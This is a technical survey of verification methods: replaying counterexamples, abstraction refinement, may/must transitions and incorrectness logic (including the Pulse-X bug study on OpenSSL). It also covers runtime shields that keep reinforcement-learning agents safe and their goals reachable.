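If the model covers the machine, the machine's real disturbances and modelling errors are among the signals w, so the violation will also happen on the machine, as long as it can start at x₀ and apply the control u. For example, if the point with wind starts at height 2 and climbs at full speed, it is between 2.5 and 3.5 after one second. It is certain to hit an unsafe set that begins at 2.4, even if the real wind is much weaker than the model allows. If the unsafe set begins at 3.4, the point hits it only in a strong upward wind, which may never occur.

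Proofs that an agent can reach its goal already have this form. Bounds that are too wide can prevent such a proof from succeeding, but any proof that does succeed is still correct.

### Replaying a witness

A more direct check is to run the witness on the real system. FlexiFal does something similar in a second method, which replaces the model with a neural network trained on simulations to predict the state for any start, input and time. Existing tools for finding mistakes in neural networks then search for a start and input for which the network predicts an unsafe state. The network can err in either direction, so its predictions give neither an inner nor an outer approximation.

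Kundu and colleagues therefore replay every candidate on the original model. If the model stays safe, they exclude the candidate and search again. One oscillator problem needed up to nine such corrections before they found a real violation. The method found violations in 14 of the 37 test problems, and 13 of the others had requirements that it cannot handle. The replay can take much longer than the search. In a model of cars following one another, the search took 0.11 seconds on average and the replay 23.5 seconds.

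The original model is also a simulation. A replay in which the F-16 model hits the ground proves that the model can crash, but a real aircraft may behave differently.

To replay a witness on a machine, engineers put the machine in the same starting state, apply the same control inputs and measure what happens. If the machine enters the unsafe set by more than the measurement error, the alarm is true, even if the model was inaccurate, the simulation had errors or the machine didn't follow the predicted trajectory.

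A replay that stays safe is harder to interpret, because engineers can't create the gust that the witness requires or reproduce the starting state exactly. The result rules out a violation only for the starting state, inputs and disturbances that occurred.

The measured run can still be used to test the model. If no permitted disturbance lets the model reproduce the run, the model does not cover the machine, and safety proofs based on it may be wrong as well. If the model can reproduce the run, the machine may still be unable to do what the witness describes.

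This comparison has to consider the whole run. In one of Lützow and colleagues' examples, a disturbance moves a pendulum to an angle of either a or −a, where it stays for the next step. Both angles are possible at both steps, but the model cannot go from a to −a. A measured run that did so would contradict the model but still pass a check of each moment separately. In their tests, models fitted to each moment separately covered 99% of new pendulum runs by that standard, but could not reproduce any of them as a whole. Their statistical guarantees also don't carry over to replays, because engineers choose these runs for being dangerous rather than sampling them from normal operation.

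Some replays are too dangerous to carry out as they are. For a drone that might hit a wall, engineers can remove the wall and measure whether the drone crosses the line where the wall stood. But this also changes the test, because air flows differently near a wall.

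## Confirming alarms in finite abstractions and programs

Computer programs and digital circuits move from state to state in separate steps, so a verifier can follow them without the errors that time steps introduce when simulating a differential equation. The difficulty is the number of states, since ten 32-bit variables have about 10⁹⁶ possible combinations of values. Verifiers therefore group the states into cells and analyse the resulting finite abstraction. Engineers can do the same for a continuous system by laying a grid over its state space.

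Suppose a system has four states, numbered 1 to 4, and only two steps, 1→2 and 3→4. It starts in state 1, and state 4 is unsafe. We put 2 and 3 in one cell, so the cells are {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. A may-transition goes from one cell to another if at least one state in the first has a step to a state in the second. The may-transitions are {1}→{2, 3}, because of 1→2, and {2, 3}→{4}, because of 3→4. They form a path from {1} to {4}, so the verifier raises an alarm. The alarm is spurious, because the abstract path enters {2, 3} at state 2 and leaves it from state 3, while the real system gets stuck in state 2.

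May-transitions cover every step the system can take, so the cells they connect to the start form an outer approximation.

### Replaying an abstract path

In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) developed an algorithm that settles such alarms automatically by replaying the abstract path with the system's real steps. It starts with the allowed initial states in the first cell, finds every state they can reach in one step, and keeps those in the next cell on the path. It then repeats this for each remaining cell. Each set it computes is an inner approximation, so the alarm is true if the last set contains a state. In our example the sets are {1}, {2} and the empty set, so the path is spurious.

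The replay also shows where the path breaks. In the last cell it reached, {2, 3}, the system can reach state 2 but not state 3, which has the only step to the next cell. The algorithm splits this cell into {2} and {3}. The new abstraction has only the transitions {1}→{2} and {3}→{4}, which do not connect, and this proves the system safe.

Larger cells can also contain states that the replay doesn't reach and that have no step to the next cell. Clarke and colleagues give an example with twelve states in four cells of three. The replay reaches only state 9 in the cell {7, 8, 9}, and only state 7 has a step to the last cell, so state 8 could go with either when the cell is split. Clarke and colleagues prove that, with several variables, such leftover states make it NP-hard to find the split that creates the fewest new cells, so no known algorithm finds it efficiently in every case. Their program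 puts the leftover states with those that have a step to the next cell.

A counterexample can also be a loop. A traffic light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If we merge green and yellow into one cell called "go", that cell has a may-transition to itself, because green leads to yellow. The abstraction then has a path that stays in "go" forever, which would violate the requirement that the light always turns red again. The algorithm tests such a path by replaying the loop, and the size of the smallest cell on the loop limits how many rounds it needs. If that cell has n states, a trajectory that passes through it n + 1 times must visit one of them twice, which closes a real loop.

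A system with finitely many states allows only finitely many splits. So, unlike the refinement loop for continuous systems, the procedure always ends with a real counterexample or a proof, provided that violations of the specification take the form of paths or loops.

Clarke and colleagues tested their program on a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. The design still had about 500 registers after the company's engineers had simplified it by hand, and two other verifiers could not handle it. Theirs found a previously unknown bug after three refinements.

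### Transitions that hold for a whole cell

A replay computes with the system's original states, which can take a lot of time and memory. Sometimes the abstraction itself contains enough information to confirm an alarm. Ball, Kupferman and Yorsh (2005), in *Abstraction for Falsification*, use two kinds of must-transition for this:

- A transition from cell A to cell B is must+ if every state in A has a step to some state in B.
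- It is must− if every state in B has a step from some state in A.

Their example uses the command x := x − 3, where x is a whole number, and the cell x > 6. The transition from this cell to itself is not must+, because 7, 8 and 9 become 4, 5 and 6, which lie outside the cell. But it is must−, because every number in the cell can be reached by subtracting 3 from another number in the cell.

In our four-state system, {1}→{2, 3} is must+, because the only state in {1} has a step to 2. It is not must−, because no step leads from 1 to 3. If we add the step 1→3, the transition becomes must−, and every state in the cell {2, 3} is reachable. The may-transition from {2, 3} to {4} then guarantees a real path, because the system can reach whichever state in {2, 3} that transition starts from. Here the path is 1→3→4.

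An abstract path is real if it consists of any number of must− transitions, then at most one may-transition, then any number of must+ transitions. The proof starts from the may-transition, which stands for at least one real step, say from p to q. The must− transitions guarantee that p has a predecessor in the cell before it, that this state has a predecessor in turn, and so on back to the first cell. The must+ transitions guarantee that q has a successor in the next cell, and so on to the last. Together, these states form a trajectory of the real system. If there is no may-transition, we can use any state in the cell where the must− transitions end as both p and q.

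Ball and colleagues attribute the rule for must− transitions followed by must+ transitions to a 2004 paper by Ball. The may-transition adds only the step from p to q. A second may-transition would break the proof because it might not start from a state where the first one ends.

The proof guarantees only that some state in the first cell works as a start, so every state in that cell has to be an allowed start. If all the transitions are must−, the system can reach every state in the last cell, and a single unsafe state there makes the alarm true. Otherwise the proof guarantees only that the system can reach some state in the last cell, so every state there has to be unsafe. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) also uses "may" and "must" for properties of cells. A property "may" hold on a cell if at least one state in it has the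 property, and "must" hold if all of them do.

Must− transitions correspond to a forward inner approximation. From an initial cell, they lead only to cells in which every state is reachable. Must+ transitions correspond to a backward inner approximation. Followed backward from the target, they lead only to cells in which every state can reach the target. The general rule confirms an alarm when the forward approximation overlaps the backward one or has a step into it. A must+ transition doesn't specify who chooses the step, so if the environment chooses it, the transition doesn't prove that an agent can reach a goal.

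These labels can still leave a true alarm undecided. Suppose the only steps are 1→3 and 3→4. The system can reach state 4, but both transitions have the same labels as in the original system, where state 4 is unreachable. Ball and colleagues deal with this by attaching a condition to each transition, leaving the cells unchanged. For {1}→{2, 3}, the condition describes the states in which the step can end, and for {2, 3}→{4}, the states from which the next step is possible. With the steps 1→3 and 3→4, both conditions describe state 3, so the path is real. In the original system, the first describes state 2 and the second state 3, so they do not overlap.

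Godefroid, in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification*, argues for abstractions with both may- and must-transitions because they can prove or disprove any property expressible in temporal logic. Checking them takes no more computation than checking conservative abstractions, which can only prove properties of all behaviours. But *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* points out that computing the must-transitions in advance takes an exponential number of calls to a theorem prover. It proposes a different inner approximation and shows that each method can find reachable states that the other misses.

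### Incorrectness logic

Program logics describe sets of states with formulas instead of a fixed list of cells. The best known is Hoare logic, which dates from 1969. Let post(P) be the set of states in which a program c can end if it starts in a state that satisfies P. The Hoare triple {P} c {Q} means post(P) ⊆ Q, so Q is an outer approximation of post(P).

Peter O'Hearn's incorrectness logic (2020) reverses the inclusion. The triple [P] c [Q] means that Q ⊆ post(P), so the program can reach every state in Q from some state in P. A must− transition gives the same guarantee. Koutavas and de Vries had already studied such triples in *Reverse Hoare Logic* (2011) as a way to specify randomized algorithms. For a program that shuffles cards, a Hoare triple can express that the result always contains the same cards, while a reverse triple can express that every order is possible. O'Hearn added separate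 results for normal endings, marked "ok", and errors, marked "er".

In *Program analysis*, Bruni and Gori (2024) compare the two logics on a one-line program that sets y to 42 if x is even and otherwise does nothing. The table includes two of their cases and one in which both triples hold.

| Before | After | Hoare triple | Incorrectness triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | y = 42 and x is even | false: an odd x leaves y at 0 | true |
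| y = 0 and x is even | y = 42 | true | false: x = 1, y = 42 is unreachable |
| y = 0 | y = 42 and x is even, or y = 0 and x is odd | true | true |

Suppose the program then checks y and stops with an error if y = 42. An analyser whose only information about y is that it lies between 0 and 42 raises an alarm, and would do the same if the check were for y = 20. The incorrectness triple in the first row proves that the alarm for 42 is true, because it lists reachable states with y = 42. The Hoare triple in the last row shows that the alarm for 20 would be spurious.

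The second row shows that a proof of an error has to keep track of facts such as x being even. Without that fact, the result y = 42 is too broad. A proof in Hoare logic can drop such facts because this only makes Q larger, but in incorrectness logic dropping them can add unreachable states. Bruni and Gori show that even Hoare's standard rule for assignments becomes invalid. Applied to the command x := 42 when y is already 42, it would give the result x = y, which includes the unreachable state x = y = 3.

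### Leaving out paths and loop rounds

An incorrectness proof may, however, leave out entire paths. Suppose a program can run either c₁ or c₂. It can reach every state that either branch can reach, so if every state in Q is reachable through c₁, every state in Q is reachable in the whole program, whatever c₂ does. An analyser can therefore ignore c₂ and still report only real errors. A Hoare proof has to cover both branches, because an omitted branch might end outside Q.

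The same argument applies to loops. The states reachable after a loop are those reachable after zero rounds, one round, two rounds, and so on. An analyser that stops after two rounds finds only some of these states, but every state it finds is reachable. For instance, suppose x starts at 0, a loop adds 1 to x any number of times, and the program fails if x is 1,000 when the loop ends. After at most two rounds, x can be 0, 1 or 2. These values are a correct inner approximation, but they don't include the 1,000 that causes the error.

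O'Hearn's logic also has a rule for proving that the loop can reach the error without going through the rounds one at a time. We choose a formula P(n) that describes states after n rounds, here x = n. If [P(n)] c [P(n + 1)] holds for every n, where c is one round of the loop, then the loop can reach every state in P(k) from P(0), for any k. Taking k = 1,000 gives the proof. An ordinary loop invariant such as x ≥ 0 can't prove this, because it is an outer approximation.

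*Incorrectness Proofs with Underapproximation Invariants*, by Takhar and Roy, reports that this rule has been difficult to automate. Existing tools instead unroll loops a limited number of times, which works well for shallow bugs and less well for deep ones. Takhar and Roy's proof system, I3, does not use the formulas P(n). In *On Extending Incorrectness Logic with Backwards Reasoning*, Verbeek, Sefat and colleagues (2025) summarize the effect of a whole loop at once, and verified all their theorems with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. *Cyclic Proofs in Hoare Logic and its Reverse* (2025) handles loops in both logics with proofs whose steps may refer back to earlier ones.

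Some logics with similar names cannot confirm an alarm. *Partial Incorrectness Logic* (2025) studies triples that may include states the program never reaches, much as some correctness proofs allow for a program that never terminates.

According to *Outcome Separation Logic* (2023), a straightforward combination of a Hoare proof and an incorrectness proof in one logic inherits the restrictions of both. The proof can neither forget facts nor skip paths, which are the shortcuts that make each logic practical for large programs. *Outcome Separation Logic* offers a different combination, which proves errors reachable and can also cover all the ways a program may end.

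### Pulse-X and the bugs it found

In *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) tested whether this theory helps to find bugs in practice. They started from Infer, an analyser that Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft use to find bugs, although it is based on a logic for proving that bugs are absent. When Infer fails to prove code correct, it uses rules of thumb to decide whether to report the failure. To build a new analyser, Pulse-X, Le and colleagues kept Infer's technique for analysing one function at a time and replaced the underlying logic with a version of incorrectness logic for programs that manage memory.

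Pulse-X computes incorrectness triples for each function and reuses them wherever another function calls that function. It can therefore analyse a fragment of a program in minutes, before the rest is available. It looks for memory leaks and null-pointer errors, in which a program tries to use a memory address it does not have.

Analysing functions separately raises a new question about what counts as a true alarm. For example, a function deref(x) that writes the number 10 to the address x crashes if x is null, so the triple [x = null] deref(x) [er: x = null] is valid. But other functions may never pass it a null address. Le and colleagues call such an error latent, because it depends on how other code calls the function. An error is manifest if the function can reach it from every possible starting state. A function that always calls deref with a null address has a manifest error.

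Le and colleagues note that the definition of a manifest error has the form of a must+ transition. It follows that if a program can call a function with a manifest error, some real execution leads from the program's start to an error. They prove this as the True Positives Property. Outside the main function, Pulse-X reports null-pointer errors only if they are manifest. It reports all memory leaks, because a leak is rarely the caller's fault.

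Le and colleagues ran both tools on two versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. For the old version, they counted how many of the reported problems the developers had since fixed.

| OpenSSL version | Tool | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.1h | Pulse-X | 26 | 19 (73%) |
| 1.0.1h | Infer | 80 | 39 (49%) |
| 3.0.0 | Pulse-X | 30 | 15 (50%) |
| 3.0.0 | Infer | 116 | not assessed |

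Infer found more bugs in the old version of OpenSSL, but Pulse-X raised fewer unhelpful alarms. The tools had only 8 fixed bugs in common, so neither makes the other redundant. In the new version, Le and colleagues judged 15 of Pulse-X's reports to be real, 5 doubtful and 10 probably false. They submitted the 15, and OpenSSL's maintainers accepted them all.

A maintainer at first replied that one of these bugs was a false alarm. Pulse-X had reported that a memory request could fail and return a null address, but the maintainer said that the function making the request, app_malloc, stopped the program in that case. OpenSSL had two functions with that name. The error trace from Pulse-X showed that the code called the one that did not stop the program, and the maintainer then changed it. Another bug, a leak in a 426-line function, was nearly three years old. The maintainer suggested a different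 fix from the one submitted, but Le and colleagues ran Pulse-X on it and found that the leak was still there.

Pulse-X raises false alarms despite the True Positives Property because its implementation departs from the theory. When a function's code is unavailable, Pulse-X assumes that the function could return any value. All the false alarms that Le and colleagues observed in OpenSSL involved such unknown code. Suppressing every report of this kind would also have hidden 5 of the 15 real bugs in the new version.

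An older tool, UC-KLEE, also analyses functions separately. On OpenSSL it found 5 real memory leaks and raised 267 false alarms, not counting one part of the library. Pulse-X reported 14 leaks in the old version, 7 of which developers later fixed. The comparison is rough because the two tools did not analyse exactly the same version.

### Reachable errors that nobody fixes

Developers may object that a reachable error is not always worth their attention, and Pulse-X's results support this. In the old version of OpenSSL, it found 280 latent errors that it did not report. Most looked like false alarms when Le and colleagues inspected them, and many remain unfixed. The triples are correct, but the functions probably never receive the inputs that cause the errors. In a talk on the study, Le and colleagues gave "Don't Spam the Developers!" as the first axiom of large-scale bug catching.

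Reporting only manifest errors partly answers the objection, but it also leaves out some important bugs. One OpenSSL function requests memory when a counter is zero and does not check whether the request succeeded. Pulse-X classified the error as latent because it depends on the counter. The main program calls the function with the counter at zero, and the developers fixed the bug after Infer reported it in 2015. Pulse-X could in principle have reported the error at that call, but the call comes after 20 conditional statements and two loops, and the analysis reached its limit on the number of paths before getting there.

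The strict definition also excludes a function that frees memory and then writes to it, because each triple for this error assumes something about the memory beforehand. Le and colleagues therefore relaxed the criterion slightly. Meta built the relaxed version into a related tool, Pulse, and used it on codebases with millions of lines. Developers fixed over 80% of the bugs it reported. This fix rate is good evidence that adding a filter to the reachability proof can make the reports useful, though it doesn't account for important bugs that the filter removed.

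*Outcome Logic* (2023) traces the problem to the triples, which give a guarantee about every result when developers need one about every input. The triple [any x] deref(x) [er: x = null] is valid in incorrectness logic because the error is reachable from one of the permitted values of x, but it doesn't show a developer which value is dangerous. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023) instead requires that every permitted starting state can lead to the error, as in a must+ transition, so the condition has to be x = null rather than "any x".

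Derek Dreyer and Ralf Jung had suggested triples of this kind to O'Hearn in 2019, according to *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic*, but the triples did not fit well with the way Pulse skips paths. Suppose a program sets y to 42 if x is even and to 7 if x is odd. If the analyser drops the result y = 7, an incorrectness triple that starts from any x remains valid. A triple stating that every input can lead to one of the listed results becomes false, because odd inputs no longer do. The analyser would have to go back and remove the odd inputs from the triple.

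*U-Turn* (2025) uses a forward pass with incorrectness logic to find reachable errors, then a backward pass with sufficient incorrectness logic to look for the inputs that can cause them. The backward pass reuses the forward pass's choices, such as which paths to drop and how far to unroll loops. A developer who sees the inputs that cause an error can judge whether they would ever occur.

Even an input that does occur may cause only minor harm. Vanegue's *Adversarial Logic* extends incorrectness logic to assess how severe a security flaw is. It adds an explicit attacker and separates the attacker's knowledge from information internal to the program. An analysis can then examine whether an attacker could exploit a reachable error, for instance to extract secrets over several runs of the program.

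## Keeping a goal reachable and ensuring that it is reached

One execution that reaches an error is enough to prove that a program has a bug, but one path to the goal doesn't prove that a shielded agent will reach it. The agent may take another path and enter a state from which the goal is unreachable. Even if the goal always remains reachable, the agent may never reach it.

### Four claims about a goal

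Someone who says that a shielded agent "can reach its goal" might mean any of four claims:

- The goal is reachable: at least one run leads to it. A run is a sequence of actions that the shield permits, together with the environment's responses.
- The goal stays reachable: from every state the agent may visit, at least one continuation leads to it.
- The agent can force the goal: it has a strategy that leads there whatever the environment does.
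- The goal is inevitable: every run leads to it.

Branching-time logic, which describes the different futures a system may have, uses E for "on some run", A for "on every run", F for "at some moment" and G for "at every moment". The goal is reachable if EF goal holds, stays reachable if AG EF goal holds, and is inevitable if AF goal holds. The claim that the agent can force the goal has the earlier form ∃u ∀w ∃t, except that the agent may now react to what it observes.

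A small task shows how the claims differ. At Start, the agent may go to A, go to B or wait. At A and B, it may choose "go" or "stay". From A, "go" leads to Goal. From B, "go" leads to Goal or Crash, and the environment chooses which. The task ends at Goal or Crash.

A safety-only shield forbids "go" at B, because the environment could choose Crash. An agent that enters B must then stay there, safe but unable to reach the goal. A goal-preserving shield also forbids entering B.

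| Shield | Reachable | Stays reachable | Agent can force it | Inevitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | no: Crash | yes | no |
| Safety-only | yes | no: B | yes | no |
| Goal-preserving | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Goal-preserving, without "wait" and "stay" | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Entering B poses no danger, so a shield that interferes as little as Alshiekh and colleagues require must allow it. The trap at B therefore does not come from an overcautious model.

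Under the safety-only shield, the agent can force the goal by going through A, but it can also lose the goal by entering B. Conversely, suppose the environment may respond to "go" at A by sending the agent back to Start. Under the goal-preserving shield, the goal then stays reachable because the environment might let the agent through, but the agent can't force it. A designer who expects no help from the environment therefore needs the stronger condition that the agent can force the goal from every state it may visit.

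### Why blocking actions does not rule out waiting

Control engineers have studied the second claim since the 1980s, when Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of supervisors for systems that change state only when an event occurs, such as factory lines. A supervisor can disable some events, like starting a machine, but not others, like the machine breaking down. The designer marks the states in which a task is complete. A supervisor is nonblocking if every sequence of events it allows can continue to a marked state. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) count this theory among the origins of shielding.

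If Goal is the marked state, the safety-only shield is blocking and the goal-preserving one is nonblocking. The definition of nonblocking requires only that some continuation to Goal exists, and it may include events the supervisor doesn't control. Reaching Goal under a nonblocking supervisor may therefore depend on a cooperative environment, as in the version of the task where the environment can send the agent back to Start.

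Computer scientists use a similar condition, called machine closure, for specifications that combine a safety property S with a liveness property L. The pair is machine closed if every finite run that S allows can continue in a way that satisfies both S and L. Some authors say that L is live relative to S. Here S contains the runs that the shield permits, and L contains the runs that reach Goal. With the safety-only shield, the pair is not machine closed, because a run that enters B has satisfied S so far but can no longer reach Goal.

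With the goal-preserving shield, the pair is machine closed, which also explains why the shield can't prevent endless waiting. However long the agent has waited at Start, it can still go to A and then to Goal. The shield blocks only actions that make the goal unreachable, so it never blocks "wait".

The shield could impose a deadline, such as a limit of three idle steps in total. The agent would then reach Goal within five steps. But the deadline also forbids every run with four idle steps, including those that would have reached Goal one step later. Any larger limit would also forbid some runs that reach Goal. A real agent may have a good reason to wait. For example, a drone may be better off waiting for the wind to drop before it flies.

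Even if a shield always leaves the agent an allowed action, the agent may still lose the ability to reach the goal. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a shield "realizable" if an agent that has complied so far can always keep complying, whatever the environment does. The safety-only shield is realizable because an agent in B can comply forever by staying there.

### When random choices lead to the goal

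If the shield doesn't make the agent move on, the way the agent chooses its actions might. Suppose it picks uniformly at random among the permitted actions. Under the goal-preserving shield, it moves from Start to A with probability 1/2 at each step, and from A to Goal with probability 1/2 at each step. From Start, it therefore reaches Goal within two steps with probability 1/4. From A, the probability is 3/4. Wherever the agent is, it has at least a 1/4 chance of arriving in the next two steps, so the probability that it has not arrived after 2n steps is at most

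(3/4)ⁿ.

After 20 steps this bound is 5.6%, while the exact probability is about 0.002%. The agent is late only if fewer than two of 2n fair coin tosses come up heads, which has probability (2n + 1)/4ⁿ.

Under the safety-only shield, the agent at Start goes to A, goes to B or waits, each with probability 1/3. It almost certainly leaves Start eventually and is equally likely to go to A or B, so it ends up trapped with probability 1/2. Giving it more time doesn't lower that probability.

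The same reasoning works for any system with finitely many states if the goal stays reachable and each combination of a permitted action and a possible result has at least some fixed probability p > 0. Let m be the largest number of steps that any state needs to reach the goal along its shortest path. In every m steps, the agent has at least a pᵐ chance of reaching the goal, so the probability that it has not done so after km steps is at most (1 − pᵐ)ᵏ. This tends to zero as k grows, but may do so very slowly. If the agent must make 20 correct choices in a row, with two equally likely options each time, and every mistake sends it back to the beginning, it needs about 2.1 million steps on average.

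The argument fails if the agent's policy is deterministic. An agent that always chooses "wait" at Start never leaves, and the shield has no objection. It can also fail if the agent explores less and less. Suppose the agent leaves Start with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. Each action always has a positive probability, but the agent still waits forever with probability

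(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

The argument can also fail when the environment is adversarial. The agent still arrives with probability 1 if the environment sends it back to Start at random half of the time, but it never arrives if the environment sends it back every time, no matter how the agent randomizes its choices.

With infinitely many states, there may be no largest distance m. Suppose an agent on an endless road has three permitted actions, one that takes it a step closer to the goal and two that take it a step further away. The goal stays reachable from everywhere, but an agent that chooses uniformly at random has only a 1/2 chance of ever arriving from one step away, and a (1/2)¹⁰ chance, or less than 0.1%, from ten steps away.

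### Shields for agents that cannot see their exact state

Researchers who build shields for partly hidden environments rely on a version of the random-choice argument. In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) study agents that receive only partial information about where they are. Such problems are commonly modelled as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In one example, an agent in a maze can see only which neighbouring cells are open, so three corridors look the same from inside. Going south leads to the goal in one of them and to a forbidden cell in the other two. An agent that doesn't know which corridor it is in has to go north first to find out.

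The shield therefore tracks the set of states the agent might be in and treats each such set as a single position. It permits an action only if every set that could result is winning, meaning that some policy from that set reaches the goal with probability 1 and never enters a forbidden state.

Junges and colleagues distinguish two properties of a region of such sets. The region is deadlock-free if the agent always has an action that keeps it inside. It is productive if it is deadlock-free and every position in it has a path to the goal that uses only actions that cannot take the agent outside. In the small task, where the agent sees its state, the region {Start, A, B, Goal} is deadlock-free under the safety-only shield, but B keeps it from being productive. Removing B makes it productive. A deadlock-free region is enough for a safety requirement, but an agent with a goal needs a productive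 one.

Junges and colleagues point out that an agent may stay where it is even inside a productive region. They prove that it reaches the goal with probability 1 if its policy is fair. A fair policy takes every permitted action infinitely often at any position it visits infinitely often. They consider most reinforcement learning policies fair because these policies randomize over all actions. But the agent whose chance of leaving Start shrinks from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 also randomizes over all its actions, and half of its runs are not fair. Fairness is a safer assumption for an agent with a fixed minimum amount of exploration than for one that stops exploring as it learns.

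*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested these shields with learning agents in six grid-based tasks. Over 5,000 training episodes, unshielded agents broke the safety rules an average of 3,153 times per task, and shielded agents never did. The shield also made it easier to find the goal. In a maze of hidden traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps.

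Another task, Evade, was much harder. The agent has to reach an escape door while avoiding a faster robot. A random agent succeeded only 8% of the time with a shield and about 1% without one. This is compatible with the theorem, because the theorem gives no upper limit on the number of steps and the test episodes ended after 350. Carr and colleagues note that a shield can also enforce a deadline, and the guarantee then covers a finite number of steps.

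In a task with patrolling robots, one of their unshielded agents learned to wait in a corner that the robots could not reach instead of going to the goal. It lost one point for each step of the episode and scored −100, when the best possible score was 991. A goal-preserving shield would allow this behaviour if the goal stays reachable from the corner.

These shields become hard to compute as the number of states grows, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a shield for each. This lets them handle environments about a hundred times larger. Like the earlier shields, these keep the agent out of dead ends but can't force it to reach the goal without similar assumptions about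 how it behaves.

The shields need a model of which results each action can have, but the model doesn't have to include their probabilities. For pure safety, the model may as usual include extra results that can't really occur. For shields that keep a goal reachable, Carr, Junges and colleagues require a model with exactly the real possibilities, because an extra result could be the model's only path to the goal. If the model shows that "go" at A sometimes leads to Goal, but in reality a door there is jammed, the shield will let the agent enter A and the agent will never get out.

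### Keeping a goal achievable when the model is wrong

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) deals with models that turn out to be wrong while the agent is running. The specifications are written in GR(1), or Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, a restricted form of temporal logic. A GR(1) specification requires the system to satisfy certain guarantees if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. Both the assumptions and the guarantees can include rules about single steps and conditions that must hold infinitely often. The restriction allows a controller to be computed in polynomial time, whereas the time for full linear temporal logic can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification.

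Georgescu and colleagues compute a winning region from the specification. It contains the states from which the system can force all its guarantees as long as the environment keeps to the assumptions. The shield blocks an action only if it breaks a step rule or leads out of this region. In the small task, the shield would forbid entering B and permit waiting. They prove that the agent always has a permitted action and that liveness stays achievable from every state it visits, but add that liveness is "strictly not enforced". Their guarantee is stronger than AG EF because the agent can force the goal from every state it visits, but the shield doesn't ensure that the agent reaches it.

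The shield loses this guarantee if the environment breaks an assumption, so a separate program monitors the environment for violations. When it detects one, a learning algorithm weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened, and a synthesis tool checks whether the system can still ensure its guarantees. If it can't, the tool produces a strategy the environment could use to violate them, and the learning algorithm uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees too. The program then computes a new shield. This procedure sometimes gives up some goals to keep the others achievable.

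The first case study is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, and must be off after methane appears, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict, so the repaired specification does not require the pump to run while methane is present.

Georgescu and colleagues also consider the liveness requirement that high water is always cleared eventually. No controller can ensure this if methane may stay forever, so they assume that methane is absent for two consecutive steps infinitely often. Two steps of pumping are enough to clear high water in their model. No finite observation can refute this assumption, since the methane might always clear later. The monitoring program can therefore at most issue a warning when it has not seen a methane-free period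 for a long time.

The table shows the results in a mine where high water and methane can occur together. Rewards closer to zero are better, since both pumping and high water reduce the reward.

| Controller | Followed both repaired pump rules | Reward | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 0% | −821 | – |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 | – |
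| Learning agent, no shield | 0% | −672 | – |
| Learning agent, original shield | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | 100% | −765 | 19% |

The adaptive shield followed the rules as reliably as the repaired fixed controller and cost much less, because the agent could choose when to pump within the rules, for example when electricity was cheap.

The second case study is Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before it runs out of oxygen. The specification assumes that oxygen falls by one unit per step. In the test, it fell twice as fast once it reached 48 of 64 units, so the submarine could no longer rescue divers at some depths and return to the surface in time. In one recorded repair, the program kept the oxygen rule and removed the requirement to rescue divers in two of the depth zones.

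Shields based on the original oxygen rate failed in almost every test episode. With the adaptive shield, the submarine never ran out of oxygen and scored 58.8 on average, compared with 75.6 for a shield that used the correct rate from the start. With two other safe learning methods, the submarine also never ran out of oxygen, but it scored only about 20 because the behaviour it learned was very cautious.

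The success rates in both studies measure safety. In the mine, success means following the two pump rules, which concern single steps. In Seaquest, it means never running out of oxygen. Georgescu and colleagues don't count rescues toward success because the shield can't enforce them. The experiments are good evidence that the repair restores safety after an assumption fails, but they don't show how often agents reach the goals that the shield keeps reachable.

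### Shields that make the agent arrive

Anand and colleagues built a shield that does enforce liveness, called Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs). It works on trained agents that choose actions probabilistically, and it changes those probabilities while the agent is running.

The changes follow a strategy template, which compactly describes many winning strategies. The template can contain three kinds of rules: the agent must never take an unsafe action, it may take a "co-live" action only finitely often, and if it keeps returning to the states of a "live group", it must keep taking one of the actions in that group. In the small task, entering B is unsafe, going to A is a live group for Start, and "go" is a live group for A.

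The shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. For each live group, it counts how often the agent has visited one of the group's states since last taking an action from the group. It multiplies this count by an enforcement parameter γ and adds the result to the probability of the live actions. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, removes any action whose probability is no greater than a threshold θ, and rescales again. Co-live actions lose probability each time the agent takes them.

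Suppose the trained agent at Start waits with probability 0.99 and goes to A with probability 0.01. After it has waited k times, the shield lowers the share of waiting to

0.99 / (1 + γk).

With γ = 0.1, this share is 90% after one wait and just under 50% after ten. The agent has about a 3% chance of still being at Start after ten steps, compared with 90% without the shield. If θ = 0.05, the shield removes "wait" altogether after 188 waits, so the agent must then go to A. This happens after 19 waits with γ = 1 and after 18,800 with γ = 0.001.

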